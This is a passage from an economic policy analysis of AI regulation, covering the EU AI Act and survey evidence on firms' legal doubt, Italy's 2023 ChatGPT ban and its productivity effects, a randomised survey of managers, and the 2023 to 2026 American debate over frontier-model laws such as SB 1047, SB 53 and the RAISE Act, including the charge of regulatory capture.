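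The AI Act has not yet made firms feel more certain. In Eurostat's survey, the share of non-users citing legal doubt as a reason was 52.5 percent in 2024 and 53.6 percent in 2025, as the Act's first rules began to apply. The share citing data protection rose from 48.8 to 52.7 percent. Two years are too few to show a trend, and firms that resolved their doubts and started using AI are no longer counted among the non-users. The question also does not mention the AI Act, so firms may have been thinking of copyright, liability for errors or the GDPR. The survey is still one of the few regular measures of how clear firms find the law.

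Commentators tend to treat the AI Act as a secondary cause of Europe's lag behind the United States in business AI adoption. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* attributes some of the lag to the Act, but more of it to scarce capital and skills.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, citing privacy concerns. The ban gave researchers an unusually clear event to study because it was sudden and applied only in Italy. Its likely effect was unclear at the time. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), written soon afterwards, notes that ChatGPT was only a few months old and that nobody had reliable figures on how widely people used it at work.

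*Beyond Code* (2025) used difference-in-differences to study software developers and estimated that the productivity of Italian users fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the ban. Losing ChatGPT probably reduced productivity by more than this, because some Italians got around the block. Searches for "VPN", a tool that can hide a user's location, rose during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. If, for example, a third of the affected developers kept using ChatGPT this way and were just as productive as before, an average fall of 8.7 percent would mean that the others' productivity fell by about 13 percent. The actual share of developers who got around the block is unknown, because the search figures cover all Italian internet users.

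*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that the ChatGPT ban did not affect GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant based on technology from the same developer. Its estimates therefore measure the effect of losing ChatGPT, not of losing AI help in general. It also finds that the effect varied between groups of programmers.

Unlike most rules people have in mind when they argue about AI regulation, Italy's ban took effect without notice, and no amount of compliance work would have let an Italian developer use the website lawfully that day. The results therefore show the effect of taking away a tool that people have begun to rely on, not the effect of a law that lets a product stay on the market but requires its developer to document and test it. They do suggest that a regulator who acts suddenly against a popular product harms its users as well as its developer,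 and studies of firms' compliance costs would leave out the harm to users.

### Telling managers about possible rules

The only randomised evidence comes from an American survey of more than a thousand managers, which Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, conducted before most governments had proposed any AI law. They later published it as Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*. Each manager in the treated groups read about one of four things:

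- a general AI law, based on the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill then before Congress;
- rules from the agency that oversees the manager's industry, such as the FDA for health care;
- existing laws that already apply to AI, such as those on negligence and discrimination;
- a data privacy law, based on California's.

A control group read about none of them. All the managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the following year, and the average was about 3.4. Because the managers were assigned to groups at random, any differences between the groups beyond random variation must come from the information.

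Managers who read about the general law planned to use AI in about 16 percent fewer processes, or roughly half a process fewer. Reading about a single agency's rules had a smaller effect. Managers also planned to spend two to three percentage points more of their AI budget on strategy, and less on training staff and buying software, according to Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*. They planned to hire more managers too. This shift toward strategy and management looks like a fixed compliance cost that appears before any rule exists.

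The experiment measures what managers expect when someone draws their attention to the law, not the effects of the law's clarity or strictness. Managers in the third group read about existing law, which had not changed, and still planned to use less AI. Brookings reports that such reminders can increase managers' uncertainty. The information covered duties but not benefits, such as greater trust among customers, so the experiment was unlikely to find that regulation encourages adoption. Managers' plans in a survey may also differ from what they would do when a competitor starts using AI.

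Agency rules may have had a smaller effect because managers prefer a regulator they know, which would be a gain from clarity. Managers may equally have expected lighter rules from agencies. The agency for road vehicles was known at the time for removing obstacles to self-driving cars, and information about regulation reduced planned adoption in health care and retail but not in transport. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give one group a vague rule and another group the same rule with guidance on how to comply.

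Small firms, with revenue below $10 million, reacted more strongly than large ones, even though most small firms would have been exempt from the general bill. It would have applied only to firms with revenue of at least $50 million or personal data on more than a million consumers. An exemption does little for small firms that don't know they are exempt, and some German app developers seem to have been similarly unsure how little of the GDPR applied to them.

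## The American dispute over rules for the largest AI developers, 2023 to 2026

The AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI, so a ten-person company that sells hiring software can face its heaviest duties. American lawmakers who worry about the most powerful models have written rules for only a handful of the largest developers. These rules should cost small firms little, but critics have argued since 2023 that they would protect the leading companies.

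### From licences to thresholds

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. Critics replied that established developers would get licences easily while newcomers waited. Stigler had said that industries seek this kind of control on entry. Altman had asked lawmakers to spare start-ups and open-source projects, but the objection still had force, because a firm without a licence cannot sell its model however much it spends on compliance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testified to the Senate that July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes his testimony as a call for well-considered regulation and acknowledges that such calls have led to accusations of regulatory capture.

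Congress did not adopt licensing, and officials turned to compute thresholds. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Developers can estimate a model's compute before training starts, so they know whether a rule will apply. But compute is a rough guide to danger, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, warns that thresholds can miss smaller models that gain worrying abilities through more efficient training.

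California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and took too little account of risk.

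Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law doesn't require audits and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 had tied them to the cost of a model's compute. For a model whose compute cost $200 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, compared with $20 million under SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and a similar Illinois law in July 2026.

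| Measure | Status | Who it covers | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside audits | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Never became law | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 72 hours | Every year | 10 percent of compute cost, then 30 percent |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days | None | $1 million |
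| RAISE Act, New York | Starts in January 2027 | As in SB 53, except academic research | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| AI Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Starts in January 2027 | As in SB 53 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the three state laws, any developer above the compute threshold must publish a report with each new model, describing its intended uses and any restrictions, and must report serious safety incidents. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The laws define these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.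 These details come from Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

New York also requires large developers to register and share the cost of running the scheme. KPMG lists that duty only for Illinois, but Gluck cites the section of New York's bill that contains it.

These laws define who must comply more clearly than what they must do. Gluck notes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires any specific test, so a developer has to judge how much testing is enough. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

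### Who pays the fixed cost

If a law's heavier duties cost every developer $5 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter of it on compliance. If the duties applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million, the start-up would pay nothing, and a developer with revenue of $30 billion would pay about 0.02 percent of it. Fixed costs usually take a larger share of a small firm's revenue, but with the threshold only the large firm pays.

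The problem remains among firms above the threshold. A developer with revenue of $600 million would pay 0.8 percent of that, fifty times the largest firm's share. If these laws entrench anyone, they will probably do so at the expense of mid-sized firms trying to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Few such firms exist. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a LessWrong post about a federal draft with similar tiers, notes that nearly every developer is currently either large or exempt, and that a lab with ample investment but no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, would face only the lighter duties.

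A developer with just under $500 million in revenue might hold back its growth, as French firms did to stay below 50 employees. But an AI company that doubles its revenue every year would gain little by waiting.

### How the rules could still affect small firms

A fixed threshold covers more firms as training runs grow. If a firm uses C operations to train its best model and multiplies that by g each year, it reaches a threshold T after this many years:

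log(T ÷ C) ÷ log(g)

In October 2026, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected to a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The EU presumes systemic risk at the same level. A start-up that uses 2 × 10²⁴ operations today and triples the amount every year would reach 10²⁵ in about a year and a half and 10²⁶ in about three and a half years.

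A revenue threshold largely resolves this objection, because a start-up with small sales escapes the heavier duties however much compute it uses. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the revenue of affiliates, so a start-up that belongs to a large group may still face those duties. KPMG expects the number of companies above the thresholds to rise, perhaps rapidly, by 2030. Updating the definitions can keep the laws narrow. California's officials can only recommend changes to the legislature, while New York's regulator can make them itself, which is quicker but harder for firms to predict.

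Large developers may also pass duties on to their customers by contract. A lab that has 72 hours to report an incident needs its customers to tell it about problems quickly, so it may require them to keep logs, restrict certain uses and have someone on call. A start-up that builds its product on the lab's model has little power to refuse. App developers were in a similar position when Google and Apple decided how to comply with the GDPR.

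Rules might also discourage developers from releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) are published so that anyone can run and adapt them. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so if the law or the courts might hold the developer responsible for later harm, the safest choice is not to publish the weights. Small firms that use open-weight models would then have to rent a model from a large lab. Meta, which published its own models, made this argument against SB 1047.

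The state laws may also bind a firm that adapts someone else's model. They count the computation used in later modifications as well as in the original training, so under a strict reading a start-up that modifies an open-weight frontier model could qualify as a frontier developer. It would then have to publish reports, though not a full risk plan.

The state laws are too new for anyone to have measured any of these effects. A count of the firms that a law covers would not include contracts or withheld models.

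### Many state laws, one federal law or neither

A company that operates across the United States may have to follow the laws of many states. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls this patchwork costly, confusing and self-defeating, and argues that a federal AI law must preempt, or override, state ones. The cost can be large for a small firm. A start-up that sold hiring software in 20 states and needed $30,000 of legal advice on each state's law would pay $600,000, compared with $30,000 under a single law.

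That example concerns ordinary business uses of AI. The laws for the largest developers are much more alike. All three use the same thresholds and require the same core document. A developer can meet all three laws' deadlines by reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours and all others within 72 hours. KPMG suggests that these laws could become a national standard in practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which also covers state bills and foreign rules, finds broad agreement but continuing differences over definitions and scope. The patchwork argument is therefore stronger for hiring software than for frontier models.

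Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with laws that the administration considers onerous. Vinals Musquera and Brennen argue that the order may itself create uncertainty. The order did not repeal any state law, and according to KPMG it was still unclear by August 2026 whether the administration would challenge the three frontier laws. Developers therefore have to prepare for the New York and Illinois laws, which take effect next month, without knowing whether those laws will remain in force.

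Congress could remove that doubt by suspending state laws itself, but without a replacement, firms would not know when rules might return or what they would require. A second analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that Congress does not usually override state law without a federal substitute. Federal officials can also act against developers when no AI law exists. The Institute for Law & AI objects to federal action taken under powers that lawmakers never designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the company affected. A firm may find such action harder to predict than a published state law.

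In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Three years of uniform rules would help a developer plan its next model, but not a product it expects to sell for a decade. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) describes a letter from more than 200 lawmakers in 42 states who oppose any override. In July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier oversight as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

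Defenders of state laws say these laws let the country try different approaches. But according to an article in the legal publication Lawfare, states rarely design their laws as experiments and seldom repeal them. The article makes a partial exception for SB 53 because officials must regularly review its definitions.

### What the studies behind the Brookings essay measured

Vinals Musquera and Brennen write in an April 2026 Brookings Institution essay that uncertainty is far more disruptive to innovation than regulation itself. To support that ranking, researchers would have to measure both effects on the same outcome, preferably in the same firms. The essay describes no evidence of this kind.

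- **Medical devices.** Stern found faster approvals after the FDA published guidance, but did not compare this gain with the gain from lighter requirements.
- **Nanomedicine.** The researchers did not estimate the cost of obeying a clear rule, so they had nothing to compare the effect of uncertainty with.
- **The GDPR.** Vinals Musquera and Brennen suggest that uncertainty may partly explain why German firms moved towards incremental innovation. But the study relied on what managers said about data protection rules as a whole, which mixes uncertainty with burden.
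- **Monetary policy.** One study links uncertainty about monetary policy to less corporate investment in innovation. That concerns interest rates and credit, and says little about whether a firm can understand a safety law.

The essay also cites an estimate that the GDPR cut exposed firms' profits by 8 percent, though two of the estimate's three authors had replaced it with a much smaller one in 2024. This error works against the essay's own argument because it makes regulation look more burdensome.

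Medical devices offer the closest comparison, and they do not support the ranking. Rogers found more patents and new firms under lighter rules, while Stern's finding on guidance covers only the speed of approval. Because these outcomes differ, neither effect is demonstrably larger, but the bigger documented change in innovation came from reducing the burden. Bernanke's theory also makes the effects of burden and uncertainty hard to rank, because uncertainty about a rule matters most when its harshest version would be very costly. There is much better evidence for the essay's narrower claim that uncertainty can delay investment and that guidance can help.

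### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea. Senate negotiators were then drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Later that month the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

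On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a fuller plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the overall pace. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits.

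Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report his reason: it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His argument is sound if the law covers those models but much weaker if the law has thresholds like California's, so the dispute depends heavily on where Congress sets them.

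VandeHei and Allen reported on 2 December that there were still no new federal laws. Londono (2026) reports in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want heavier rules, but that the president, who prefers light ones, could veto a bill.

#### What lobbying can and cannot prove

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which suggests that rules for frontier models do not simply protect the leading labs. Anthropic gave the bill cautious support after lawmakers had weakened it. Many start-ups also opposed it, although few could have trained a model that reached its $100 million threshold. They may have feared losing open-weight models or expected the threshold to fall. Some may have misunderstood the bill. Small American firms in the managers' survey seem to have made a similar mistake when they reacted to a law that would have exempted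 them.

Large developers also disagree about what they want from Congress. Anthropic backed all three state laws and now wants binding federal tests. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's 2026 federal proposal details how to override state laws but is much vaguer about thresholds. The proposal would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation ran late. A firm that seeks such a law may mainly want relief from state rules. That would be a commercial motive, but the law would do little to keep rivals out.

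Anthropic has commercial motives as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that it was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. It had already agreed to let evaluators into its offices, so a law requiring this would cost it less than it would cost a rival that had not. By Salop and Scheffman's reasoning, such a law could be profitable for Anthropic even though it would bear some of the cost, but the rivals affected would be other large labs.

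The proposed wait between models could help or hurt the leader. Suppose two labs each need 180 days to build a new model, and one is 60 days ahead. If both must wait another 90 days for each model, the leader stays 60 days ahead. If the rule covers only the strongest model, the follower avoids the 90-day wait and overtakes the leader within one generation.

Amodei's stated reason is that only a law can make every developer comply. He could give that reason out of sincere concern about safety, a wish to impose costs on competitors, or both. A firm may also support a moderate rule because it expects a harsher one. To find out whether a rule protects its supporters, researchers would need to check whether challengers near the threshold stop training large models, merge or fail to raise money, and whether the leaders' prices or market shares then rise.
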